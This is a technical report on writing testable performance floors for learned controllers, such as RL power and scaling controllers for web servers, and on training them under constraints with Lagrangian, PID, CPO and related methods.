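# Verifying that learned controllers respect performance floors in deployed systems

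## Learned controllers and the performance floors set for them

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures and adjusts a system to keep it doing what its operators want. A household thermostat is one example. Data centres, office buildings and mobile phone networks also depend on controllers, most of which follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes how computing still relies on hand-tuned rules. Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running services across many machines, by default compares one measure of how busy the machines are with a threshold, and adds or removes copies of the service accordingly. Such rules are robust and need little computing power, but they react only to the current reading, and someone has to retune them for each installation.

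A learned controller is a program whose rule for choosing actions comes from data or trial and error rather than from an engineer. Operators want learned controllers mainly because they can save resources such as electricity, processor cores or warehouse stock. Saving alone is easy, since a server that is switched off uses no power. The problem is hard because the controller must also keep service at or above a set level, called the performance floor. An upper limit on delay or temperature is also a performance floor, expressed as a maximum instead of a minimum.

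### Policies, rewards and trial and error

A controller's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), a simulated benchmark for programs that scale a web service, offers five actions: remove two copies of the service, remove one, change nothing, add one, or add two. A policy for that task is any function that picks one of the five for every situation the program can observe. Mathematically, it is a probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation s.

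Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The designers define a reward, a number that scores the result of each step, such as the negative of the watts used, minus a penalty if service was too slow. The learning program starts with an arbitrary policy, acts, collects the reward, and shifts the policy towards actions that were followed by higher rewards. An action can cause trouble later, so the program maximizes the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The program has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, so much of the training takes place in simulators or on old operating logs.

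Imitation learning can also produce a controller, by fitting a policy to recorded decisions. *SAIR* (2026) instead uses a large language model to make the scaling decision, giving it examples of past actions that earned good rewards.

A learned policy will make free use of anything its designers leave out of the reward or weight too lightly. Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published a scaling controller in 2019 whose cost formula gave a weight of 0.90 to meeting the service target, 0.09 to machine costs and 0.01 to configuration changes. When Khilji and colleagues ran it, the learned policy made roughly 1,500 configuration changes in each stretch of test workload, against 56 for a plain threshold rule, but this difference hardly affected the published score.

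The threshold rule in that comparison is a baseline controller, the hand-written controller that operators run now or would run if they removed the learned one. Savings and losses are hard to interpret without a baseline.

### A fleet of web servers

The following example and its numbers are invented, and later sections return to it. A learned controller sets the processor frequency on 1,000 web servers many times a minute. Lowering the frequency saves power but slows the server. The performance floor requires that at most 1% of a server's requests in a 5-minute window take longer than 200 ms, and that at most 1 window in 1,000 breach this limit.

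The baseline controller runs every server at full frequency, which draws 300 W per server. The learned controller reduces the average to 255 W, saving 15%, or 45 kW across the fleet and about 394 megawatt-hours a year. Each server has 288 windows a day, so the fleet has 288,000, and the floor allows 288 of them to fail.

Full frequency is a realistic baseline. Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024) note in *SmartOClock* that cloud processors always run at the highest "turbo" frequency that power and heat permit.

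### Why saving leads towards the floor

Let P(f) be the power a server draws at frequency f, b(f) the probability that a window breaches the floor, and c the penalty for a breach in the reward. Training adjusts the policy to minimize P(f) + c·b(f). Well above the floor, b is practically zero, so lowering the frequency saves power with almost no added risk of a breach. The policy therefore lowers the frequency until b begins to rise, and settles where P′(f) = −c·b′(f). At that point, a further small reduction in frequency would increase the expected penalty by as much as it reduced power. A larger penalty raises the chosen frequency somewhat, but rarely enough to eliminate breaches.

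A textbook queue illustrates how little room is left there. Suppose a server can finish 100 requests a second at full frequency, its speed is proportional to frequency, and 60 requests a second arrive at random. In the simplest model, the share of requests slower than t seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)t), where μ is the service rate and λ is the arrival rate. At full frequency, 0.03% of requests take longer than 200 ms. The controller can lower the frequency to about 83% of full before that share reaches 1%. If the load is then 5% higher than expected, the share rises to 1.8%, compared with only 0.06% at full frequency. If the load stays that high, the window is a breach.

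Cooling a building works the same way, but more slowly. The controller saves energy by letting the chilled water run warmer, so if the rooms may not exceed 24 °C, the policy that uses the least energy holds them at about 23.8 °C. A thermometer that reads 0.3 °C too low then puts them over the limit. Walls and air take time to cool, so any correction takes effect late.

In a mobile network, a learned controller can save power by putting radio cells to sleep at night and letting neighbouring cells serve their users. The performance floor is a minimum data rate. To save as much power as possible, the controller wakes only as many cells as the forecast traffic needs. If a late train then brings 300 passengers into a district, the network there has no spare capacity for them until another cell wakes up.

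Data from real systems support the first half of this argument better than the second. Google's Autopilot sets limits on the processor time and memory that each job may use. In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) measured the slack, the gap between the limit and actual use, at 23% for jobs under Autopilot and 46% for manually managed jobs. Autopilot saved resources by narrowing this margin, yet the number of jobs that suffered badly from running out of memory also fell by a factor of ten. People had been guessing at the limits, and their wider margins were not always where jobs needed them.

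In *Virtual Machine NUMA Placement at Scale*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to place virtual machines (rented slices of a server) close to the memory they use. Their best reinforcement learning model beat the best hand-written rule on average but produced 44% more placements bad enough to count as performance anomalies. To close this gap, they had to add a separate safety mechanism that estimates the future risk of each action.

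Leaving a large margin everywhere is not a solution either, because it wastes capacity. *ProtoRAIL* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a server on which three customers' virtual machines reserve 16 cores each but use fewer than 6, 12 and 8 cores 99% of the time. The server counts as full, yet 28 of its 60 physical cores are idle.

### Where such controllers run in late 2026

Many studies propose learned controllers, but few test them at real sites. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 had tested their method only in simulation, while 5 had tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact counts may be slightly off. A review they cite found a similar pattern in heating and cooling,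 where under a quarter of the reinforcement learning studies were tested in a real building.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, looked for documented field use across industries and found few qualifying cases, because many papers described as "real-world" report results from a simulator or old logs. None of the cases comes from radio networks. Google's data-centre cooling, perhaps the most famous example, does not meet Rawat's criteria for confirmed reinforcement learning. Its best-documented result, a 17.9% cut in cost, came from model predictive control, which plans each action with an explicit model of the plant, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

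The table separates controllers in live use from those in live trials.

| What the controller sets | How it learned | Stage reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders for all products on Alibaba's Tmall shop, over 100,000 of them | Reinforcement learning | Live use, October 2025 | Rawat |
| Processor and memory limits for jobs at Google | Statistics on past use, plus ideas from reinforcement learning | Live use, over 48% of the fleet's resource usage in 2020 | Rzadca and colleagues |
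| How finely to encode each frame of a YouTube video | Reinforcement learning | Live use on part of the traffic, 2022 | Rawat |
| Cooling of a data centre | Reinforcement learning from logs | Live in one production data centre, 2025 | *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* |
| Cooling of two commercial buildings | Reinforcement learning from logs | Live trials of about three months, 2022 | Rawat |
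| Placement of virtual machines inside servers at a public cloud | Reinforcement learning | Early live trials, 2026 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Share of the requested cores that a virtual machine gets at Microsoft | Imitation learning | Live trials with some internal customers, May 2025 | Wang and colleagues |

The Alibaba case is the clearest and bears directly on floors. When the company extended the policy to its whole catalogue in April 2025, goods spent one to two days less in stock, and the share of days a product was sold out did not change. The comparison was with a simulation of the old system, which is weaker evidence than a live control group. Rawat also observes that companies use reinforcement learning for a narrow task inside an existing system, and that gains over a well-tuned predecessor are typically one or two percent.

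Khilji and colleagues, writing in June 2026, go further about one field, stating that reinforcement learning is not in production use at scale for service orchestration. Service orchestration means deciding how many copies of an online service to run, where to put them, how to route requests among them and how to share out capacity. They report that hand-written rules handle routing and placement, and that the evidence for resource allocation comes only from simulation. For scaling, they list Autopilot, which they class as a hand-made method with machine learning added.

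The claim mostly holds. Autopilot is certainly large, but its learning part runs many variants of a moving-window rule and picks, for each job, the variant that would have done best on that job's history. Rzadca and colleagues say only that they borrowed ideas from reinforcement learning. The virtual machine placement system is still in trials. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, is an exception if its system still runs as described. AntTech's *Meta Reinforcement Learning Framework for Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud Environments* describes a fully managed capacity system that forecasts traffic and chooses the scaling action in a single reinforcement learning pipeline. The company built it because its applications used less than 10% of their capacity on average. The paper is weak evidence of scale, because it is the company's description of its own system and is based on work from 2022.

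So the claim is fair for reinforcement learning in orchestration, with one possible exception. It does not hold for learned controllers in general, where Autopilot is a counterexample, or for reinforcement learning outside orchestration, where Alibaba's warehouses are. Absence from production also does not prove that the method is inferior. Khilji and colleagues re-tested three well-known systems and concluded that the published comparisons cannot establish whether it is.

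### Four ways to lose a floor

Sometimes the floor is badly written. If the operators of the web servers had limited only the average delay to 200 ms, the controller could have answered 95% of requests in 100 ms and the rest in two seconds. The average would have been 195 ms, so the controller would have met the floor despite the two-second delays. This problem should be fixed in the first stage of the work, writing a specification, which states the floor precisely enough for a program to decide whether a record of operation meets it.

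A policy may break its performance floor even when the floor is sound. *SAIR* reports that rewards with a simple threshold produce policies that add capacity only after service has fallen short, then swing between too much capacity and too little. Training under an explicit constraint makes such a policy less likely, and proofs and tests before release should catch it if one still appears.

A policy that passed every test can fail later because conditions change. Zhao and colleagues found that, within a month, up to a quarter of the situations their model encountered did not appear in its training data, and the share of badly placed virtual machines rose from 4.5% to 19%. Runtime monitoring addresses this problem by using a program to check whether the system meets its performance floor as it operates, and to hand control to a simple, trusted fallback when the check fails.

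The last possibility is a breach that the measurement misses. Suppose the web servers log a request only when they finish it. If users give up after ten seconds, their requests are never logged, so the slower a server gets, the more of its worst cases go uncounted. Every window appears to meet the floor and no alarm sounds. The breach must then be found by searching for silent degradation and by having auditors check the measurements against a second source.

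## Writing the floor so that it can be tested

A specification should lead any two programs that check the same record of operation to the same verdict. "99% of requests take less than 200 ms" does not meet this standard. It leaves open which requests count, on which machines, over how long and under how much load, and a learned controller is likely to exploit such gaps.

Companies that run large online services already write such statements. They call the quantity they measure a service level indicator and its target a service level objective, or SLO. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's handbook for reliability engineers, gives an example: 99% of calls of a certain type, averaged over one minute and across all backend servers, finish in under 100 ms.

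### Metric, unit and window

Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring the number of good events divided by the total number of events. With a 99.9% target, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks can fail up to 3,000 of them and still meet the target. Average response time can hide both slow requests and changes in them. In an example from Google, the average stayed flat all day while the response times of the slowest requests changed considerably.

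With a 200 ms threshold, a ratio counts a request that takes 201 ms the same as one that takes 20 seconds, so it doesn't reward a controller for speeding up a request that is already late. Google therefore suggests several thresholds at once, such as 90% of requests within 100 ms and 99% within 400 ms. The thresholds should reflect the point at which users start to complain or leave. Copying them from current performance would be a mistake, because a floor set at full-frequency performance leaves the controller no room to lower the frequency.

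Whether a system meets its floor can depend on the unit over which performance is measured. Suppose that 0.5% of requests are slow on 950 of the web servers and 8% are slow on the other 50, with equal traffic everywhere. The fleet average is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.875%, which passes the 1% limit even though 50 servers are at eight times that limit. A controller under a fleet-wide floor could therefore save power by severely slowing a few servers while the others keep the average within the limit.

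Smaller units prevent this but make the measurement noisier. Google notes that customers who send very few requests show either perfect or terrible service, depending on luck. The same happens to a quiet server at night. If its true share of slow requests is 0.5% and it handles 100 requests in a window, there is a 9% chance that two or more will be slow, which counts as a breach. With 18,000 requests, the chance of a breach is practically zero.

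Window length matters in a similar way. If a server stalls for 15 seconds and every request in that time is slow, 5% of requests are slow in a 5-minute window but only 0.4% in a one-hour window. With fixed windows, the result also depends on when the stall happens. A 4-second stall makes 1.3% of requests slow if it falls within one 5-minute window, but only 0.7% in each of two windows if it is split evenly between them.

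The tolerated share of breaches also needs a stated period and population. The fleet is allowed 288 breaches a day, which is the number of windows one server has in a day, so a single server could breach its limit all day, every day, without the fleet missing its floor. A separate cap for each server prevents this, but it needs a longer period, because 1 in 1,000 of a server's daily windows is less than one. Google favours a rolling four-week period for such tallies, which always contains the same number of weekends.

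### Operating conditions and the baseline

No controller can meet a floor under unlimited load. In the simple queue described earlier, even a server at full frequency exceeds the 1% limit once more than 77 requests a second arrive. Mogul and Wilkes (2019), in *Nines are Not Enough*, propose that providers pair expectations about the service with expectations about customers' behaviour, so that both sides share the risk. For the web servers, the floor could apply only when the load is at most 75 requests a second.

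The controller must not be able to cause the condition that exempts it from the floor. Slow responses make users click again, and the extra clicks could push the load above 75. Counting only first attempts toward the load avoids this.

Operators must also choose between an absolute floor and one relative to the baseline controller. Under the absolute 1% limit, a controller could raise the slow share from 0.03% to 0.9%, a thirtyfold increase, and still pass. Users might well notice, since Google warns that they come to rely on the performance they get, even when it is better than the company promised. A relative floor, such as "at most 0.2 percentage points above the baseline", would rule out such an increase. It is also a better test of the controller, which would not fail because of a bad day that would have affected any controller. However, a relative floor requires some servers to stay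 on the baseline for comparison. It also protects users less well than an absolute floor, because it permits any decline that the baseline shares, such as a software update that slows every server.

### Four readings of "must not fall below"

Let S be the share of slow requests in a window chosen at random from all servers and times. The table shows how four interpretations of the 1% limit apply to the fleet with 50 slow servers.

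| Reading | Formula | Result for that fleet | What the reading permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | E[S] ≤ 1% | Met: 0.875% | Any breach, if better windows offset it |
| With a stated probability | P(S > 1%) ≤ 0.001 | Not met: 5% of windows breach | Rare breaches of any size |
| In the mean of the worst cases | CVaR(S) ≤ 1%, over the worst 5% of windows | Not met: 8% | Some breaches, if the worst 5% still average 1% or less |
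| Always | P(S ≤ 1% in every window) = 1 | Not met | No breaches |

Let q(u) be the slow share that a fraction u of windows exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst fraction α of windows is then (1/α)·∫q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

Averages can hide wide variation over time as well as across machines. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each step to the left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and a step to the right ends both. If average damage may not exceed 5 units, the optimal policy steps left with probability 5/6 each time. About 17% of runs then cause no damage, and about 13% cause more than 10 units. If the limit applies to every run instead, the optimal policy causes exactly 5 units in each run.

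The probability reading is ambiguous until the specification defines what the probability refers to, such as one window or a whole run. If each window breaches with probability 0.001, independently of the others, a server still has a 25% chance of at least one breach in a day. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a limit on the chance of any failure during the whole run a joint chance constraint. It is hard to train for directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of failures instead. That number is never smaller than the chance of at least one failure, so applying the same limit to it is safe but stricter than necessary. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise shows that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply the probabilistic limit, though the two are not equivalent.

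A probability limit also does not measure how bad a breach is. If every request failed in 288 windows a day, the fleet would still meet its allowance. A CVaR limit can restrict severity. For instance, requiring the worst 1 in 1,000 windows to average no more than 5% slow requests would permit small breaches but not total failures.

*Saute RL* (2022) notes that the last reading is much stronger than the average and CVaR versions. It suits limits that protect equipment or people. It is usually unattainable for response times because hardware fails, and Google advises against such absolutes as needlessly expensive.

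### Signal temporal logic

Ordinary sentences become clumsy when a floor involves timing, such as how quickly service must recover. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for such requirements. Its simplest formulas compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and larger ones combine these using "not", "and", "or" and two time operators, G ("always") and F ("eventually"), each over a stated interval (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

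If x is latency in milliseconds, G₀₋₁₀(x ≤ 200) requires latency to be at most 200 ms at all times from minute 0 to minute 10. Besides a yes or no, the logic yields a robustness score, which measures how far the record is from the boundary between the two. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) gives the standard rules:

- A comparison scores its margin, here 200 − x.
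- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in the interval, and "eventually" the highest.

With a limit of 200 ms, readings of 180, 195 and 230 ms have margins of 20, 5 and −30 ms. The score is the smallest margin, −30 ms. Without the last reading, the score would be 5 ms, and every reading could rise by up to 5 ms before the formula failed. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states that a positive score proves that the record satisfies the formula and a negative score proves that it does not. If the score is exactly zero, the result depends on whether the specification uses "at most" or "below".

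A recovery requirement nests "eventually" (F) inside "always" (G). Let s be the slow share in each 5-minute window. The formula G₀₋₁₄₄₀ F₀₋₁₀(s ≤ 1%) requires that, at every moment of the day, a window within the limit is at most ten minutes ahead. Suppose five successive windows have slow shares of 0.4%, 1.6%, 1.3%, 0.7% and 0.5%. Plain "always" scores −0.6 percentage points because the second window exceeds the limit by 0.6 points. The recovery formula scores +0.3 because the best window in the ten minutes after that breach is 0.3 points below the limit.

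The score does not distinguish one reading of 230 ms from a whole day at 230 ms. Joining requirements with "and" may compare milliseconds with degrees, so someone has to put the margins on a common scale. The basic language cannot count, so to express "at most 1 window in 1,000", another program has to compute a signal first, such as the share of windows in breach so far. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) uses the logic to translate general requirements for communication networks into measurable indicators.

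### Invariant or reward term

Designers of a learned controller can either treat the floor as a condition that every acceptable policy must meet or subtract a penalty for poor service from the reward. Khilji and colleagues argue that only the first approach makes sense, because a service level objective is an invariant, a property the system must maintain. They call trading it off against other terms in a weighted sum a "category error".

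Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give this view a mathematical basis. They prove that in some problems no choice of weight leads to the best solution that respects the limit. The web servers can illustrate this. Suppose they had only three frequency settings:

| Setting | Power | Slow requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 300 W | 0.03% |
| Medium | 255 W | 0.9% |
| Low | 200 W | 1.5% |

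Medium uses the least power of the settings within the 1% limit, but a program that minimizes power plus w watts for each percentage point of slow requests won't choose it at any value of w. If w is below 68, the program chooses low, which breaks the limit, and if w is above 68, it chooses full, which saves no power.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in a simple patrol task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place between them. Depending on the weights, the robot either spends too little time in the two regions or settles in one of them. When the weights balance exactly, every policy earns the same reward, so nothing steers training towards the right one.

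Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it takes work. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to tune the penalty for a network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas relaxing a stated limit requires changing a visible number.

Defenders of the weighted reward can reply that it makes controllers easier to train. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that standard algorithms can solve the weighted problem directly. A weighted sum also still gives an answer when floors conflict and no policy can meet them all.

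Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026) provide a test of both replies in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*. They simulated systems that send tasks either to nearby servers or to a distant cloud, keeping the systems small enough to calculate the best possible policy exactly. With well-chosen penalties for each class of task, a perfect learner would come within 0.13% of the optimum. But the penalties were easy to get wrong. Operators might value critical tasks at 10 and others at 2, but adding a bonus of 1 for every task completed on time changes these values to 11 and 3, which cuts the ratio from 5 to 3.7. In one system, this mistake alone put a perfect learner 10.4% above the optimal cost.

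Training with explicit limits did little better. In the smallest system, an agent trained with Lagrange multipliers, which raised its penalties whenever it exceeded its limit, ended 10% above the optimal cost, compared with 11% for the weighted reward. Only 1 of its 10 training runs met the limit of 2.1% late critical tasks, although a policy that met it existed. The cost comparison somewhat favours the weighted reward, because the cost that Golla and colleagues measured is itself a weighted sum.

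Limits can be hard to use because they may conflict. Golla and colleagues rebuilt a published design that aims for at most 5% late tasks in each of two classes, and calculated that no policy could achieve both. The design kept raising both penalties until critical tasks counted only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the others, instead of 5 times. But the conflict was noticed only because the targets were explicit; a weighted sum would have traded one class off against the other without anyone noticing. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) handles such conflicts openly, by looking for relaxed requirements where none can be tightened without loosening another.

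The term "category error" is therefore too strong for penalties used in training. In the example, a penalty applied only above the 1% limit would lead to the medium setting if it exceeded 110 W per percentage point, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that suitable penalties are equivalent to a probability or CVaR limit if the controller can observe the cost it has accumulated so far.

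When specifying and reporting a controller, designers should state the floor separately from whatever reward they use and judge the trained policy against that floor. Khilji and colleagues show why with the scaling controller whose cost formula weighted configuration changes at 0.01. Raising that weight to 0.30 increased the hand-written rule's lead from 99 to 487 cost units. The rule won either way, but the size of its lead depended almost entirely on a weight the researchers had chosen.

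### Proxy metrics

Operators often cannot directly measure the performance that matters, so they measure a proxy. Google separates the outcome users care about from the method of measuring it, and compares three ways to measure a web page's loading time. Server logs miss requests that never arrive. Automatic test visits catch those but may miss faults that affect only some users. Code in the page comes closest to users' experience but is another system to build and keep running.

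A proxy can drift from real performance when conditions change. For example, if more users connect over slow mobile networks, pages load more slowly even though server response times stay the same. A learned controller's own actions can also change how the proxy relates to real performance.

Suppose the web servers' operators use processor utilization, the share of time a processor is busy, as a proxy for latency. They know from years of running at full frequency that only 0.25% of requests are slow at 70% utilization, so they set 70% as the limit. At night, 35 requests arrive per second, and the controller halves the frequency so that a server can finish 50 per second. Utilization is again 70%, but the queue formula gives 5% slow requests, twenty times the earlier share. The old data contained no such case because the baseline never lowered the frequency, whereas the controller lowers it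 to save power.

To check a proxy, operators need a second source of data that is closer to users' experience. Google compares support tickets with the measured loss of service each day. The two were correlated in its example, but on one day users filed 40 tickets while the metric showed no loss, and on another they filed only 5 while it showed a loss of 10% of the error allowance. Both days deserve investigation. For a learned controller, a high overall correlation is not enough, because the proxy can still fail at the settings the controller tends to select. Operators should compare the proxy with direct measurements at each frequency, and repeat the comparison whenever the controller or the software changes.

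### The web servers' floor in full

For each server and window, let s be the fraction of requests that are slow. The window is a breach if s > 0.01. The table gives the rest of the specification.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Slow request | Takes longer than 200 ms from arrival at the load balancer to the last byte sent; requests that fail or never finish also count |
| Unit | Each server separately |
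| Window | 5 minutes, extended until it contains 3,000 requests or an hour has passed |
| Tolerated breaches, fleet | At most 1 window in 1,000 each day (288 of 288,000 when no window is extended) |
| Tolerated breaches, one server | At most 20 in any 28 days |
| Recovery | Never more than two breaches in a row on one server |
| Operating conditions | Up to 75 first-attempt requests a second per server; above that, the controller must set full frequency, and operators count these windows separately |
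| Baseline | The floor is absolute; operators report the baseline controller's slow share beside it |
| Check on the metric | Monthly comparison with loading times from users' browsers |

Operators can guarantee the recovery rule because the load balancer can withdraw a server after its second breach in a row. As Google recommends, the document should also name who wrote and approved it, set a review date, and give the reason for each number, even when that reason is a guess.

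The cap of 20 allows for bad luck, since a server that breaches 1 window in 1,000 would average 8 breaches in 28 days. The fleet's daily limit has no such margin, so a controller that averaged exactly 288 breaches a day would exceed it on about half of all days. If breaches are independent, the controller has to average no more than about 240 a day to stay within the limit almost every day.

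## Training a controller under a constraint

Once the floor is a number, engineers can train a policy to save as much power as possible without letting performance fall below it. Most research on this problem uses the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit.

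*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) defines the cost of a policy π as J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], where cₜ is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor. J(π) is the same expectation with rewards in place of costs. The task is to maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit.

For the web servers, the state could include the load, the queue and the current frequency. The action is the next frequency, the reward is the negative of the power drawn, and the cost is the share of slow requests in a window. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to 100, so a limit of 0.01 per window becomes d = 1. The costs below are per window. A second floor, such as a temperature limit, gets its own cost and limit, so the designer doesn't have to choose a trade-off between temperature and response time.

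If there are few states and the designers know all the probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. A server fleet has far too many states for that, so engineers train a neural network by trial and error.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common training method turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the weight of the penalty along the way. It works with the expression

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

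where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty weight and is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Policy update.** With λ fixed, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to increase reward minus λ times cost.
2. **Cost estimate.** The new policy runs for a while, usually in a simulator, and the program averages the cost it observes.
3. **Multiplier update.** The program replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(observed cost − limit)), where η is a step size.

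With a limit of 0.01 and a step size of 10, an observed cost of 0.03 raises λ by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. A cost of 0.005 lowers λ by 0.05, and a cost of exactly 0.01 leaves it unchanged.

With this method, engineers don't have to guess the weight λ. In the queue model from the opening section, if power is proportional to frequency and the reward is minus the fraction of full power, the right value of λ is about 5. At the 1% limit, lowering the frequency by a hundredth of full speed saves 0.01 of full power and makes about another 0.2% of requests slow, for a penalty of 5 × 0.002 = 0.01. The saving and the penalty cancel, so a small change in frequency gains nothing. If the load rose, they would balance at a different frequency, and further training would find it without anyone retuning the reward.

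### Why the cost oscillates

In practice, each policy update is a small step, so the policy lags behind the multiplier λ. The cost in this example would settle smoothly if the policy adjusted fully and at once to each new λ. Suppose λ has just reached the correct value of 5 while the policy still makes 3% of requests slow. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit of 0.01, and ten rounds with an average cost of 0.02 take it to 6. The penalty is then too heavy when the cost reaches the limit, so the cost keeps falling. The servers waste power until λ comes back down, and because the policy lags then too, the cost can rise above the limit again.

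When the limit is small, λ can also rise much faster than it can fall. The cost cannot go below zero, so in this example λ can drop by at most 0.1 a round. A single round with 11% slow requests raises it by 1.0, which takes at least ten rounds to undo.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the problem in terms of control theory. The multiplier is a running total of past errors, which engineers call integral control, and badly tuned integral control is known to oscillate. They add two terms. With g as the observed cost minus the limit, their rule is

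λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·(sum of past g) + K_D·(change in g)).

The first term is proportional to the current excess, so it falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit. With K_P = 20, a cost of 0.03, which is 0.02 over the limit, adds 0.4 to the penalty. The last term raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, even before it crosses the limit. In a simulated robot task, this rule damped the oscillation and sharply reduced violations.

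The extra terms add settings to tune. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found that the rule is sensitive to its three gains and that good gains for one task rarely suit another. Their alternative starts with a limit equal to the current cost and tightens it smoothly towards the real one, so the gap between cost and limit that drives the multiplier is never large. It also estimates how much of each change in cost comes from noise and from the shifting policy. Across simulated benchmarks, it cut the rate of violations by up to 74%.

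Oscillation during training does not harm users if the controller trains in a simulator. It matters more if the controller keeps learning in the live system, and in both cases it matters when someone has to choose which version of the policy to install.

### Constrained policy optimization and later methods

Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy, not just the final one, to stay near the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls their method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), a landmark and the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee this.

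At each update, CPO considers policies whose choices of action differ from the current policy's by no more than a small amount δ. Among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, it looks for the one with the largest estimated gain in reward. If none meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. CPO calculates the penalty weight afresh at each update instead of keeping a running total.

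The guarantee can be too loose to rule out any policy. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update exceeds the limit d by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from using the new policy for only the next action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this excess is at most 1,400ε. If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. An ε of 0.1 would allow a cost 140 above the limit, so every policy satisfies the bound.

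CPO did better in experiments than this bound suggests. In Achiam and colleagues' simulations, robots earned rewards for running in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually did so eventually, but its cost spiked when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the new behaviour required a much larger penalty than the multiplier had reached. A power controller that learns a new way to save power could likewise exceed its limit before the penalty grows large enough.

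Later researchers mostly went back to multipliers and made them react faster, since CPO takes a lot of computation. Stooke and colleagues point to a 2019 comparison in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction that applies only while the cost is over the limit. It divides the excess by the square of the cost's slope, meaning how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy. The correction therefore gets gentler as the slope gets steeper, which avoids overshooting.

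In a comparison of twelve methods on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, CPO finished above the limit on at least four tasks, and its highest average cost was 33.3. A plain Lagrangian method also finished above the limit on four, though mostly by small amounts, and CSPO finished below it on all nine. These costs are averages over the last 100 rounds of training, so even the best result shows only that the policy met its limit on average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method designed to keep the policy safe in each state.

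### What an average limit leaves open

A policy that slows no requests on half of all days and 2% of requests on the other half averages 1%, which meets the limit exactly. But every window on the bad days is in breach, so half of all windows are in breach, although the specification allows only one in a thousand.

Training can lead to policies that meet an average limit but have many windows in breach, because these can be the policies that meet the average with the least power. For the servers with three frequency settings from the previous section, the lowest setting makes 1.5% of requests slow. Under an average limit of 1%, the policy that draws the least power uses this setting 66% of the time and full frequency for the rest. It draws about 234 W, compared with 255 W for the medium setting, but two thirds of its windows are in breach.

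*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) reports the same effect in a simulated double pendulum. CPO and a Lagrangian method learned policies that sacrificed safety from some starting positions and performance from others. The averages met the limit, but individual runs varied widely.

Designers can close part of the gap by changing the cost. If a window has a cost of 1 when it breaches and 0 when it does not, the average cost is the share of windows in breach, and a limit of 0.001 matches the specification. However, this cost provides a much weaker training signal. A policy exactly at the limit breaches about 10 times in 10,000 windows, give or take 3, so each estimate of its cost is noisy. A window with 0.9% slow requests also has the same cost as one with 0.03%, so the cost does not show when a window is close to breaching. The separate cap on each server's breaches requires a second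 cost.

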